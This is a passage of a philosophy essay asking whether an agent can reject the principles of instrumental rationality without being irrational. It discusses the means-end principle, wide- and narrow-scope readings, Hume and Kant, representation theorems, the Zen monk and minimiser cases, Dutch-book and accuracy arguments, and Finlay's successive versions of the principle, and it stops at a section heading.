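# Can an agent reject the principles of instrumental rationality without being irrational?

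## Three principles of instrumental rationality, and what it means to reject them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines a person as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Hardly anyone denies that this is part of practical rationality. Some philosophers think it is all of practical rationality, which implies that a person is not irrational to refuse to act morally if doing so would not serve her ends. Others think that a creature with no tendency to take means to its ends would have no intentions and perform no actions. Both groups largely take instrumental rationality for granted and argue from there. But an agent with perfectly coherent beliefs might still decline to pursue its ends effectively, and it is not obvious what mistake, if any, it would be making.

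### The principles and their vocabulary

Philosophers and decision theorists usually count three requirements as principles of instrumental rationality. The means-end principle requires an agent who intends an end to take, or intend, the means it believes necessary, or else to give up the end. Jonathan Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for him to stop buying cigarettes and to spend less time around smokers, and irrational to take no steps to quit.

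Most people have more than one end, so they also need to rank or weight their ends in a way that can settle conflicts between them. Suppose you want to finish a paper tonight and also see the last showing of a film. As Way points out, there is nothing wrong with wanting both. But you have failed to put your ends in order if you never work out which matters more, and so write half a page, set off for the cinema, turn back and end up doing neither.

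Preference consistency requires preferences to meet certain formal conditions. The best known is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well. A woman choosing among three flats violates transitivity if she prefers the first to the second for its light, the second to the third for its size, and the third to the first for its rent, and stands by all three preferences at once.

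An end is something an agent aims at for its own sake. "Aims at" can mean desires, values or intends, and the principles do not apply to all of these alike. A person can coherently want a BMW and have no intention of doing the kind of job that would pay for one. Intentions are subject to stricter requirements because they are commitments to act. You can want two incompatible things, but intending both while knowing that they conflict seems irrational. The older tradition took ends to be the objects of desire, while much of the recent literature, according to Way, takes intentions to be what matters most directly. The means-end principle stated above follows the recent usage.

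A means is anything that helps bring about an end. It may cause the end, as flicking a switch lights a room, or form part of it, as playing one measure forms part of playing a sonata. It may also be a precondition, as registering is for attending a conference, or prevent an obstacle, as a vaccination does. Many means only make the end more likely.

The means-end principle concerns a narrow kind of incoherence: intending an end, believing that it requires intending a certain means now, and not intending that means. Philosophers have narrowed the definition to exclude people who are not incoherent. The agent must believe the means is necessary, because if you intend to go to Alaska and believe that flying would get you there, you can still coherently refuse to fly, since you may be planning to go by sea. The agent must also believe that *intending* the means is necessary. A dentist who intends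 to pull a tooth believes that she will have to cause pain, but she need not intend the pain, whereas she does need to intend to use her instruments. Finally, the agent must believe that the intention is needed now. A new doctoral student who intends to get her degree need not yet intend to submit the final paperwork, because she can trust herself to form that intention in several years. Joseph Raz, a legal and moral philosopher, concluded that opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be very rare.

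Most practical choices are between means that are neither necessary nor certain to work, and for these the standard tool is expected utility. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Coherent credences obey the laws of probability, so a person with credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.41 that it will not has gone wrong somewhere. A preference is a comparative attitude, a ranking of one option or outcome above another. A utility is a number that represents how highly the agent ranks an outcome, with differences between the numbers representing differences in strength. The expected utility of an act *a* with possible outcomes *o*₁ to *o*ₙ is

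EU(*a*) = *p*(*o*₁ | *a*) · *u*(*o*₁) + … + *p*(*o*ₙ | *a*) · *u*(*o*ₙ),

where *p*(*o* | *a*) is the agent's credence that *o* will come about if it does *a*, and *u*(*o*) is the utility of *o*. Suppose a man must get to an interview and thinks a taxi 90 per cent likely to arrive on time and a bus 60 per cent. He gives utility 100 to arriving on time by bus and 0 to arriving late by bus, and takes 20 off each figure for the taxi fare. The taxi then scores 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × (−20) = 70 and the bus scores 60, so he should take the taxi. If he came to think the bus 75 per cent reliable, it would score 75 and he should take that. The means-end principle is silent here, since neither vehicle is necessary. The formula gives an answer only because he has already weighed the interview against the fare, which is a matter of ordering his ends.

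The man need not consult these numbers. A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain axioms, some assignment of credences and utilities describes the agent as preferring acts with higher expected utility.

### Two ambiguous words

Rejecting a principle can mean breaking it on some occasion, as the smoker does when he buys another packet. It can mean lacking any disposition to follow it, so that having an end never moves the agent to take the means, though it may take them by accident. Or it can mean denying that the principle has any authority over anyone. A person can do one of these without the others. The smoker may fully accept the principle he breaks. According to Way, Niko Kolodny has argued that there is no reason to comply with principles of this kind, but we can't infer from this whether Kolodny himself complies with them.

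"Irrational" is also ambiguous. Sometimes it means that a person's attitudes do not cohere. If you intend to go to medical school, believe that you must take the entrance exam, and do not intend to take it, anyone can see the fault without knowing your grades, your prospects or whether medicine would suit you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives this example, and "structural rationality" is now the usual name for this kind of coherence. At other times "irrational" means that someone has responded badly to her reasons. A woman who bets her life savings on a horse may be irrational in this sense even if her attitudes cohere. And sometimes people call conduct irrational merely because it does not get the agent what he wants. A man who wants a gin and tonic but mistakes petrol for gin will not get the drink he wants, although his attitudes cohere and,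 if the bottle was labelled as gin, he responded sensibly to his evidence. This last use is the hardest to justify, but it is common, and people often rely on it without noticing when they argue that irrationality must leave the agent worse off.

Whether an agent can reject the means-end principle without being irrational depends on which of these senses one pairs up.

If "irrational" means incoherent, an agent cannot break the principle even once without being irrational. This is true almost by definition, because the strict form of means-end incoherence is a failure of attitudes to fit together. The answer can differ if "irrational" means going against one's reasons. Suppose a madman intends to start a world war, believes that he can do so only if he intends to launch a missile, and will not form that intention. He is incoherent, but his reasons count against his intention to start the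 war and in favour of his refusal. In milder cases, reasons count against none of the attitudes. Your reasons may permit a trip to the supermarket without requiring it, so you may either get on your bike or stay at home. If you intend the trip, know that it requires the bike and do not intend to get on, each attitude is permissible on its own, but the three together are incoherent. Some philosophers reply that adopting the intention changes your reasons, or that keeping up an idle intention wastes effort, so you go against a reason after all. Incoherence can also help an agent get what he wants, as it would for the man with the petrol if he were too lazy to mix his drink.

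An agent who lacks the disposition to comply altogether might avoid incoherence for an afternoon, by luck or because he has no ends to pursue, but over a year he would achieve very little. The charge easiest to support against him is that he frustrates his own ends. An agent who denies the principle's authority need not be incoherent or frustrate his ends, because he may still comply from habit or because he likes the results. If there is in fact a reason to comply, and he has good evidence of it, his fault is a badly founded belief about reasons.

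So the question is easy to answer at both extremes. It is harder to say whether an incoherent agent has any reason to become coherent, and whether something without the disposition could have ends at all.

### Narrow and wide scope

The means-end principle itself, "If you intend the end, you ought to intend the means", can also be read in two ways. Let *E* stand for your intending the end and believing that it requires intending the means now, *M* for your intending the means, and O(…) for "you ought to see to it that …".

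Narrow scope: if *E*, then O(*M*).

Wide scope: O(if *E*, then *M*).

On the narrow reading, if you have the end, you are required to intend the means. On the wide reading, you ought to avoid having the end and believing that it requires the means while not intending the means. You can do so by intending the means, dropping the end, or giving up the belief.

The difference is hard to see when the end is harmless, but it is clear in the case of a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow reading, it follows by modus ponens that he ought to intend to kill his rival. Merely by intending to stay in power, he has created an obligation to intend a murder. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most find it unacceptable. On the wide reading, the conclusion does not follow. Deriving O(*M*) from O(if *E*, then *M*) and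 *E* would take an extra rule of logic for "ought", which is widely rejected, and the ruler can satisfy the requirement by giving up his intention to stay in power. The means-end principle includes a clause about giving up the end, so it has wide scope. Anyone who objects to the principle only because it would sanction murder is objecting to the narrow version, and can accept the wide one.

The wide reading also has problems. It treats all ways of complying alike, so the ruler would comply equally well by talking himself out of the belief that his rival stands in the way. Many people feel that some of these changes are more rational than others. Defenders answer that the principle forbids only the combination of attitudes, and that separate rules govern which attitudes one may base on which. Kieran Setiya raises a more serious objection. Suppose the ruler *cannot* give up his ambition or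 his belief. He can then comply only by intending the murder, and if one ought to take the necessary means to what one ought to do, he ought to intend it, even on the wide reading. One can deny that "ought" always passes from ends to necessary means or, as Michael Bratman does, hold that the reason to be coherent lapses when the agent cannot change. Both replies have drawbacks, but neither seems as serious as the problem the narrow reading faces in every case of a wicked end.

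### Hume and Kant

David Hume took the radical position in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he argued that actions "cannot be reasonable or unreasonable". He took reason to be the discovery of truth and falsehood. Beliefs can be true or false because they represent something. Passions, volitions and actions represent nothing, just as being thirsty or tall represents nothing, so they cannot agree or disagree with reason. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume insisted that even when a man chooses useless means, only his false judgement about causes and effects is unreasonable. He held that preferring one's own lesser good is not contrary to reason either. Taken literally, his view implies that breaking an instrumental principle is never contrary to reason. Many interpreters therefore now read him as a sceptic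 about practical reason as a whole, though others dispute this reading.

John Broome's counterexample is a man in a burning hotel. He intends to live, knows that the window is the only way out and that he must intend to go through it, and sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false belief, yet he seems clearly irrational. Hume would have to say either that no such man can exist or that nothing is wrong with the man's reason. The example does not refute Hume outright, since he could take the second option and keep his definition. But his answer then relies heavily on that definition, and one part of it fits poorly with his own psychology. He held that volitions are complete in themselves and make no reference to other volitions. Yet he also held that we will the means only secondarily, on the supposition that they will produce the good we desire. If willing a means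 depends on an end in that way, the relation between the two could fail, and a person in whom it failed could be charged with incoherence.

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant defined an end as what serves the will as the ground on which it determines itself. An end in this sense is already willed, not merely wished for. This distinction matters for his formula that whoever wills the end also wills the indispensable means within his power, so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions. He called this proposition analytic, meaning that analyzing the concept of willing an end is enough to establish it. The qualification about reason allows for cases where someone wills an end but fails to will the means. Without it, such failure would be impossible and a command to will the means would be pointless, although some philosophers defend the unqualified version.

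Commentators also disagree over the scope of Kant's principle. The dominant view has been that he meant the wide-scope version, but Schroeder (2005) argues in *The Hypothetical Imperative?* that he meant the narrow one. A wide-scope requirement binds everybody, whatever their ends, so it looks very much like a categorical imperative, a command that does not depend on what one happens to will. But Kant thought instrumental imperatives were easy to explain because they presuppose something about the agent's ends, and moral ones hard to explain because they do not. This argument is persuasive as a reading of Kant. But if the wide-scope version is the defensible one, the authority of the means-end principle is no easier to explain than that of any other demand on everyone. Jean Hampton drew that conclusion and accepted that it went against Kant's explicit wishes.

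### What kind of truth a principle could be

Kant's word "analytic" is one answer to the question of what sort of truth the principle is, if it is true. The same question arises for ordering and consistency. There are five main answers, and each gives a different meaning to rejecting a principle.

A principle of instrumental rationality might be a logical truth, or true by virtue of the concepts in it, in which case nobody could violate it. Someone who appears to intend an end but refuse the means would not really intend the end, or would not really believe that the means is necessary. Some philosophers conclude that such a principle is not a requirement at all, because a requirement is something an agent could violate.

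A constitutive principle is looser. Something must follow it, at least roughly, to count as an agent, an intention or a preference. An agent can sometimes break the principle but must have some tendency to follow it. Alex Worsnip proposes, for example, that a person does not count as intending an end if she sees clearly that she is not intending the means and has no disposition to revise anything.

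If the principle is a norm, an agent can break it once or every time and still be an agent, though one open to criticism for breaking it. We can then ask why anyone should comply, and a sceptic may answer that there is no reason to.

An assumption of interpretation is one that the observer makes. To work out from someone's behaviour what she believes and wants, we assume that she mostly does what she thinks will achieve her ends. If she runs for a bus that she knows left an hour ago, we look for some other end before concluding that she is absurdly trying to catch it. If an agent violated the principle throughout, nobody could confidently assign ends to her, but that alone would not prove that she had none.

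Finally, a principle may be an axiom of a model. A theorist assumes transitivity, for instance, because the mathematics of expected utility requires it. The woman with the three flats then falls outside the model, but the axiom does not determine whether she has done anything wrong.

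## Whether coherent beliefs commit an agent to pursuing its ends

The laws of probability constrain only credences. No credence may fall below 0. A certainty, such as that it will either rain or not rain, must have credence 1. If two possibilities cannot both hold, the credence that one or the other holds must equal the sum of the credences in each. These laws contain no term for wanting, preferring or choosing, so an agent can apparently obey them whatever it does.

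### Four patients with the same credences

Suppose four women have the same illness and each must choose between two drugs. Each has credence 0.8 that drug A would cure her and 0.3 that drug B would, so her credences that they would fail are 0.2 and 0.7. Each assigns utility 1 to being cured and 0 to staying ill.

One agent maximises expected utility, so she takes A, which scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Another minimises expected utility, so she takes B, which scores 0.3. A third tosses a fair coin to decide, and before the toss her expected utility is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. A fourth has no preference between the drugs.

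All four have the same beliefs, so their beliefs are equally coherent. If a new trial made A look less effective, they could all lower their credence in its effectiveness by the same amount. The minimiser knows that B is the worse drug and relies on that fact when she picks it. She can also believe that A is her best chance of recovery, and even that she ought to take it. That would make her odder, but the conflict would be between her beliefs and her choice, not among her beliefs. She does not violate the means-end principle either, since neither drug is necessary for a cure.

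This holds only if wanting or intending a cure is separate from belief. Some philosophers think that intentions contain beliefs about what one will do. If they are right, failing to pursue an end might involve a conflict among beliefs. The patients' credences about the drugs, though, do not support one way of choosing over another.

### The monk

The four patients all began with something they wanted, but in *What are degrees of belief?* (2007), Eriksson and Hájek described a Zen Buddhist monk who wants nothing. He looks across a valley, confident that Mount Everest is on the other side and that K2 is not. Asking him to bet on it would be pointless, because he is indifferent among all things. They concluded that if such a monk is even conceptually possible, no account that conceptually ties degrees of belief to preferences can be right.

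Their most direct target is the betting interpretation, which goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Take a ticket that pays $1 if some proposition *p* is true and nothing if it is false. On this interpretation, your credence in *p* depends on where the ticket falls in your preferences between having nothing and having a dollar:

credence in *p* = [*u*(ticket) − *u*($0)] / [*u*($1) − *u*($0)].

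If the ticket's utility is four fifths of the way from the utility of nothing to that of a dollar, your credence is 0.8. For the monk, the ticket, the dollar and nothing all have the same utility, so the fraction is 0/0. The formula therefore leaves his credence that Everest is across the valley undefined, even though he is looking at it.

A common reply is that nobody could be like this, since even the monk would surely prefer an end to suffering to a kick in the shins. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, thinks the reply makes little difference, because the preferences of ordinary people often fail to determine their credences too. If all we know about a patient is that she prefers A to B and would like to recover, her credences that she would recover with A and with B might be 0.8 and 0.3, or 0.9 and 0.1. Representation theorems pick out a single set of credences by assuming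 that the agent has preferences over an enormous range of options, many of them artificial. Elliott regards these as the least plausible assumptions in the theorems.

Elliott nevertheless defends the connection between belief and preference. In his view, the example of the monk refutes only the claim that an agent's *actual* preferences at a given time always determine its credences, which he doubts many people have held. He proposes that we also ask what the agent would prefer if its desires changed and its beliefs stayed the same. He imagines a robot with one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. Two such robots could have different beliefs but no desires, and so no preferences. If we gave both of them the same desires, they could start to prefer different things. Likewise, if the monk came to want money, we would expect him to bet on Everest.

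This is a good answer to Eriksson and Hájek, but it allows that the monk can exist. His beliefs dispose him to act in certain ways if he acquires an end, but they do not give him one. If he is possible, coherent beliefs do not commit an agent to having ends. But the monk has no ends, so he is not ignoring any. The minimiser's case bears on whether coherent beliefs commit an agent who already has ends to pursuing them, and those who tie belief to preference have a stronger reply to it.

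### Ascribing beliefs and desires together

The reply, which comes from Frank Ramsey and Donald Davidson, is that we have misdescribed her. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, first worked out how to measure credences and utilities from preferences. Davidson, an American philosopher, made the idea part of a general theory of how we understand one another.

We can observe people's actions but not their beliefs or desires, and different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same action. A woman who takes drug B rather than drug A may want to recover and think B is better, or want to stay ill and think A is better. To infer her attitudes from her action, we have to assume something about how beliefs and desires combine to produce action. Ramsey proposed assuming, "as a law of psychology", that people act on mathematical expectation, which amounts to maximising expected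 utility.

Given that assumption, an observer who sees enough of an agent's choices can work out her beliefs and desires together. The observer first looks for a proposition that the agent does not care about for its own sake, such as that a certain coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers a prize to nothing, but does not mind whether she gets the prize on heads or on tails. Then her credence in heads must be one half. The observer can then use the coin to measure her desires. If she is indifferent between a week's holiday and a coin toss that gives her either a month's holiday or none, the utility of the week lies halfway between the utilities of a month and of none. With a scale of utility, the observer can use the formula above to work out her other credences from her attitudes to other bets.

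The minimiser knows that A is the better drug and takes B. If she is maximising something, it can't be her chance of a cure, so such an observer would give utility 1 to staying ill and 0 to a cure. A then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and B has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Because she took the drug with the higher expected utility, the observer would count her as a maximiser who does not want to recover.

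The trick works for any minimiser, because inverting a utility scale makes its lowest score the highest. It also leaves her credences unchanged. If we treat drug A as a ticket that pays out a cure, the betting formula gives (0.2 − 1) / (0 − 1) = 0.8, which is her original credence.

The observer has to redescribe the coin-tosser differently. The expected utility of tossing a coin is halfway between those of the two drugs, so it can equal that of the better drug only if both drugs have the same expected utility. Since she thinks A is more likely to work, that requires a cure and continued illness to have equal utility for her. So either she does not care whether she recovers, or she values tossing the coin itself. The woman with no preference does not care about recovering either, if having no preference means being indifferent. If it means that she can't compare the drugs at all, no single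 scale of utility describes her. Once the observer has redescribed the patients, none of them wants a cure and fails to pursue it.

Davidson thought that we have grounds for ascribing beliefs and desires to a creature only if we can find a largely rational pattern in what it does.

But the redescription works only because the observer assumes that the patient maximises. The laws of probability do not entail that she does, and her choices do not show it, since they fit both descriptions perfectly. According to *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, decision theorists have rarely distinguished measuring degrees of belief and desire from justifying claims about what rational belief and desire are like. An assumption can be useful for measurement without being true of everyone, just as we take patients' temperatures on the assumption that the thermometer is under the tongue, even though it sometimes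 isn't.

### Evidence other than choice

If a minimiser who wants to recover and a maximiser who wants to stay ill would make exactly the same choices, can we tell them apart in any other way?

More evidence about the drugs can rule out a simple mistake. If the patient wants a cure and has merely confused the two drugs, showing her the trial results should make her take A. A minimiser keeps looking for the worse drug, so she switches bottles if she learns that the pharmacist swapped the labels. But a maximiser who wants to stay ill would switch too. Elliott's robot does not help us tell these two apart, because he stipulates that its designers built it to follow a decision theory much like expected utility theory. A robot built to minimise would show the same pattern of preferences as its desires varied, provided that we read every desire in reverse.

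If she minimises only when choosing drugs, and says what she means in the rest of her life, we have good reason to believe her when she says that she longs to get better. But her words would be poor evidence if she minimised in everything, because people also talk to achieve their ends. If she wanted her doctor to know that she hoped to recover, she would choose the words least likely to tell him so. She might say that she wanted to stay ill, just as a candid person who did want to stay ill would. Davidson would add that we could no longer be sure what her words meant, because we learn what people's words mean by assuming that they mostly say what they take to be true.

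We may also be able to tell what her end is from her reasoning. If she thinks, "B is likelier to leave me ill, so I'll finally get what I want," then illness is her end. But suppose she works out how soon she could travel once she is well, dwells on how much she wants to go, and then takes B without connecting that choice to the trip. Then it is more natural to say that she wants to recover and isn't acting on it. Such reasoning may be visible in what she does, but some of it is private, and she does not choose every thought she has.

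The most useful evidence of what she wanted is probably how she feels afterwards. If drug B fails, a woman who wanted to stay ill should be pleased and one who wanted to recover should be disappointed, and if it happens to work, their reactions should be reversed. Most people can't choose these feelings, so the feelings need not follow whatever rule a person uses for choosing drugs. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, follow David Christensen in arguing that beliefs and desires are connected to fear, anger and much else besides preference, and that it is implausible that only one of these connections should count. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would leave the room sooner than brush one off a desk, and we don't have to conclude that they secretly believe cockroaches are dangerous.

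Elliott agrees that these other connections matter, but he thinks the connection with preference matters most. He illustrates this with a toy scoring system in which a state needs at least 4 points to count as a given belief. It gets 3 points for playing the right role in preference, and 2 and 1 for playing two other roles. The role in preference is necessary, because the other two add up to only 3, but it is not sufficient. He also describes a child who acts as if there were a werewolf in the closet, despite having overwhelming evidence that there isn't. We say the child believes in the werewolf, because that explains his behaviour, however badly it fits his evidence.

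If desires work the same way, the patient's disappointment might not be enough to show that she wanted to recover. But the child is presumably frightened as well, so his feelings and behaviour point to the same belief, whereas the patient's point to opposite desires. The werewolf example therefore does not show whether we should trust feelings or behaviour when they conflict.

David Lewis, an American philosopher who also thought that we ascribe beliefs and desires together, came to hold a view on which the minimiser can want to be cured. As Elliott recounts it, Lewis first looked for the attitudes that would best rationalise what an agent does and would do if it learned new things. Where several interpretations did equally well, he preferred the one that gave the agent reasonable attitudes for someone with its life and evidence. Applied to one person at a time, this method still implies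 that the minimiser wants to stay ill. But Lewis later rejected interpreting people one at a time. He thought we should ask what a given brain state does in typical members of the species, and then ascribe the same attitude to anyone in that state. He called people in whom the state works differently "madmen". If the patient is in the state that makes most people seek a cure, then she wants a cure, even though in her case the state leads to drug B.

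On this view there can be an individual minimiser but not a species of them, because a state that led nearly everyone to take the worse drug would be a desire to stay ill. This seems about right, and it means the interpretive argument has a weaker conclusion than it first appeared to. The argument shows that people in general must mostly pursue their ends if we are to ascribe ends to them at all, but not that this woman must be pursuing hers.

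### What preferences leave open

Decision theorists have sometimes hoped that representation theorems would remove any remaining doubt. On this view, we can say that an agent has the credences and utilities a theorem assigns to it if they fit its preferences.

Meacham and Weisberg answer that being able to represent a cash machine as a bank clerk with a tireless work ethic does not make it one. In their example, Sherlock Holmes starts out as a perfect maximiser of expected utility. A blow to the head then gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now places a high value on putting Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would do it, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences have not changed, the theorem assigns him the credences and utilities he had before the blow, which he no longer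 has.

Perhaps no mind could work like this. But that claim depends on a view about how beliefs, desires and preferences must be related, which is not part of the theorem and has to come from psychology or the philosophy of mind.

Meacham and Weisberg's other example is closer to the patient's case. Jones has a glass of old single malt, and drinking it has the highest expected utility of his options. But he prefers to pour it down the sink, and does. His preferences may be just as consistent as those of a puritan who disapproves of whisky. So Jones can have coherent credences and consistent preferences and still act against his own ends. The same is true of the minimiser, because her choices match those of a possible maximiser and so also satisfy the usual axioms of preference.

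We could rule such people out by defining "utility" as whatever the theorem assigns. Jones would then have no desire for the whisky, by definition. Meacham and Weisberg object that telling anyone to maximise expected utility would then be pointless, since anyone with utilities in this sense does so automatically. The new definition also no longer describes the desires we refer to when we call someone irrational. When a man on a diet gives in to a slice of cake, we call him irrational because he knows that he isn't doing what would get him what he wants. On the new definition he wanted the cake more, so we would have no grounds for criticising him.

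The alternative is to make the empirical claim that anyone with perfectly consistent preferences would have the credences and utilities that the theorem assigns. But real people's preferences regularly violate the axioms, and there is little evidence about what credences and utilities people would have if their preferences never did. This objection seems stronger against using a theorem to *define* belief and desire than against the milder claim that the two usually correspond to preference. Elliott can accept the Holmes case as a malfunction and still hold that the connection is close in healthy people.

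Even the credences are not forced on us. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that preferences which fit a set of probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg give an example of such a function. Replace each credence *p* below 1 with

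*f*(*p*) = 1/(1 − *p*) − 2.

The patients' credence of 0.8 in drug A becomes 3, and their credence of 0.3 in drug B becomes about −0.57. An impossibility gets −1 instead of 0, and the numbers grow without limit as *p* approaches 1. These numbers are not probabilities. But if a patient with these degrees of belief multiplies each utility by 1 − 1/(*f* + 2), where *f* is her degree of belief, instead of by *f* itself, she will make the same choices as someone who has ordinary credences and maximises expected utility. The multiplier is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 for drug A and 0.3 for drug B, which are the original credences.

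Perhaps this is only a change of notation, like giving a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. According to *Realism and representations in decision theory*, anyone who takes credences to be real has to say whether such alternatives describe different minds or the same mind in other terms. On Meacham and Weisberg's account, Zynda answered that they describe the same mind, and that only what they all have in common is real. They have only an order in common, so we could say that a patient thinks A likelier to work than B, but not that she thinks it *much* likelier, nor that she is more confident in A than her sister is. Meacham and Weisberg think that this gives up too much, since we need facts about how confident people are to explain how long they hesitate and why one person accepts a claim that another rejects.

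Whoever is right about that, Zynda's example has the same structure as the minimiser's. Zynda changes the credences and the rule for choosing together, so that the choices stay the same, and we can redescribe the minimiser by changing the utilities and the rule in the same way. In both cases, we can't infer an agent's attitudes from its preferences until we have decided which rule it follows.

Christensen suggested treating the connection as a norm instead. If you are more confident of one thing than of another, you ought to prefer winning a prize if the first is true to winning the same prize if the second is true. The minimiser breaks this norm every time she visits the pharmacist. The norm may be a good one, but it goes beyond the laws of probability, and she can break it while obeying all of them.

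### Why credences should be coherent

Coherent beliefs might still commit an agent to pursuing its ends indirectly. If the reason for having coherent credences were that they help us get what we want, then an agent who took coherence seriously would already be taking its ends seriously. There are two main answers to the question of why credences should be coherent, that is, why they should obey the laws of probability.

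Ramsey and de Finetti introduced the Dutch-book argument. Suppose a patient has credence 0.8 that drug A will cure her and credence 0.4 that it won't. These add up to 1.2 rather than 1, so they are incoherent. If she will pay up to her credence, in dollars, for a ticket that pays $1 if the outcome occurs, a bookmaker can sell her a ticket on a cure for 80 cents and a ticket on no cure for 40 cents. Exactly one ticket wins, so she pays $1.20, gets back $1, and loses 20 cents whatever the drug does. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If her credences obey the laws of probability and she bets by them in this way, no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against her.

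The argument assumes that the agent minds losing 20 cents and bets to gain money, and neither is true of the monk. The minimiser raises a more interesting problem, because she can lose money for certain even if her credences are coherent. Suppose she has credence 0.8 in a cure and 0.2 in no cure, and she values money but minimises her expected winnings. She will pay 90 cents for the ticket on a cure and 30 cents for the ticket on no cure, since each purchase has an expected loss of 10 cents. She too pays $1.20 and gets back $1. Her certain loss comes from the way she chooses, so she could avoid it without changing her credences.

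Some defenders therefore treat the loss as a symptom of the incoherent patient's real fault, which is that she values the same thing in two ways. The two tickets together are certain to pay a dollar, yet she regards $1.20 as a fair price for them. Ramsey had something like this in mind when he complained that an incoherent person's choices would depend on how someone offered him the options. This reading makes the argument less dependent on money, but the argument still relies on a link between credences and fair prices. An agent that values nothing has no use for a fair price, and it is hard to see how the argument could count against its credences.

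The other answer appeals to accuracy. James Joyce developed it in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), and Richard Pettigrew extended it in *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016). A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the proposition is true, or to 0 if the proposition is false. One common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squares of these distances. The patient has credence 0.8 that the drug works and 0.4 that it fails. If it works, her score is (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.20. If it fails, her score is (0 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.4)² = 1.00. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would score 0.18 if the drug works and 0.98 if it fails, so they are more accurate either way. For the Brier score and a range of similar measures, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate whichever propositions are true, and no coherent set has such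 a rival.

This argument doesn't involve anyone betting or risking money. It applies to the monk as well as to the patients, because his credence that Everest is across the valley is accurate or inaccurate whether or not he has any use for it. But it gives the minimiser no reason to take drug A, because her credences about the drugs are already coherent and taking the worse drug does not make them less accurate.

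The accuracy argument borrows one principle from the theory of choice, that an option is bad if some other option is better whatever happens. An agent that rejected all principles of choice might reject this one too and say it has no interest in accuracy. Joyce and Pettigrew can reply that they use the principle to assess credences, not to advise someone who wants accurate ones, just as we can call a map inaccurate even if nobody plans to use it. If this reply fails, the agent may have no reason to keep its credences coherent, but they could still be coherent, and it could still take the wrong drug.

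## Whether an agent can intend an end and refuse the means

The minimiser, who takes the worse of two drugs, would violate the means-end principle if she intended to recover, believed that only one drug could cure her and that she had to decide now to take it, but did not decide to take it. People often seem to do this. A man swears off cigarettes and then lights one, or a student is determined to pass an exam but never opens the book.

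Philosophers disagree about whether such people intend the end and refuse the means. Some think nobody can, and that the smoker must have given up his end or stopped recognizing what it requires. Others think he can, but only if his beliefs conflict. If either group is right, no agent with coherent beliefs can refuse the means to its ends. The remaining possibility is that his beliefs are coherent and his intentions are at fault.

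### Four versions of the principle

In *Against All Reason?* (2009), Finlay argued that an agent cannot intend an end and refuse the means. He was defending Hume's view that "ought" depends on desire against Jean Hampton and other Kantians. They argue that a person ought to take the means to her ends whatever she desires, so the authority of this principle can't come from any particular desire. They conclude that someone who accepts this command of pure reason has no good ground for dismissing others, including moral ones. Finlay replied that there is no command of pure reason to take the means to one's ends.

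He proposed two tests that any command of reason must pass. It must be possible to violate, since an instruction that nobody could fail to follow gives no guidance. It must also be reasonable to expect, which means that anyone who thinks about the demand can see that it is legitimate, and nobody can raise an intelligible objection to it. A god's commands might make no sense to us, but those of our own reason have to. Finlay then took the everyday remark "If you want this, you should do that" and revised it until it passed the second test. His first version is roughly:

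IN(1): If you desire an end and an action is a means to it, you ought to do that action.

This demands too much. Some means are beyond the agent's powers. Others are unknown to her: if the antidote is in the blue bottle and she has no idea that it is, she would be more irrational to drink from the bottle than to leave it alone. There may also be several ways to reach the same end, and it would be pointless to take them all. Finlay considered requiring only the best means, but thought it unreasonable to insist that people always act in the most efficient way. He therefore limited the principle to necessary means:

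According to IN(2), if you desire an end and believe that an action is the necessary means to it that you can perform, you ought to do that action.

Where several means would work, he treats taking one of them as the necessary means. For example, someone who can reach Leeds only by train, coach or car must take one of the three.

IN(2) still has defects. A man who sets out to do what is necessary and trips over his own shoelaces is clumsy, not irrational, so at most he ought to *try*. The timing is wrong too. If he wants something on Monday that requires an action on Thursday, he should not attempt the action on Monday, and if he no longer wants the thing by Thursday, he need not attempt it then. The most serious defect appears when a man wants to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary and can get one only by stealing it. IN(2) implies that he ought to steal it. This is the bootstrapping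 problem again, and Finlay solves it by letting the man give up his end:

According to IN(3), if you now desire an end and believe that an action you can now perform is necessary for it, you ought now either to try to do the action or to stop desiring the end.

The trouble with IN(3) is that it still concerns desires. Someone who values world peace may come to believe that only the slaughter of half the world's population would bring it about. He will despair of peace, but it would be absurd to demand that he stop valuing it, and he may be unable to. The principle should apply only to ends that a person wills, as Kant said, and so Finlay had to work out what willing is. It can't be deciding, because a decision is over in a moment and the principle should still apply afterwards. Nor can it be making an effort, since someone who decides tonight to drive to work tomorrow makes no effort tonight.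 The state that begins with the decision and later produces the effort is intention:

IN(4): If you now intend an end, and believe that an action is the necessary means to it and that you can perform that action, you ought now either to intend the action or to stop intending the end.

This may seem to excuse someone who intends to act now but doesn't. Finlay answers that someone who intends to do something now is already trying to do it, and that a person can intend to do something without trying only if the action is in the future. IN(4) is close to the usual form of the means-end principle, and it is hard to see how anyone could object to it.

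### Why the last version may be a law of logic

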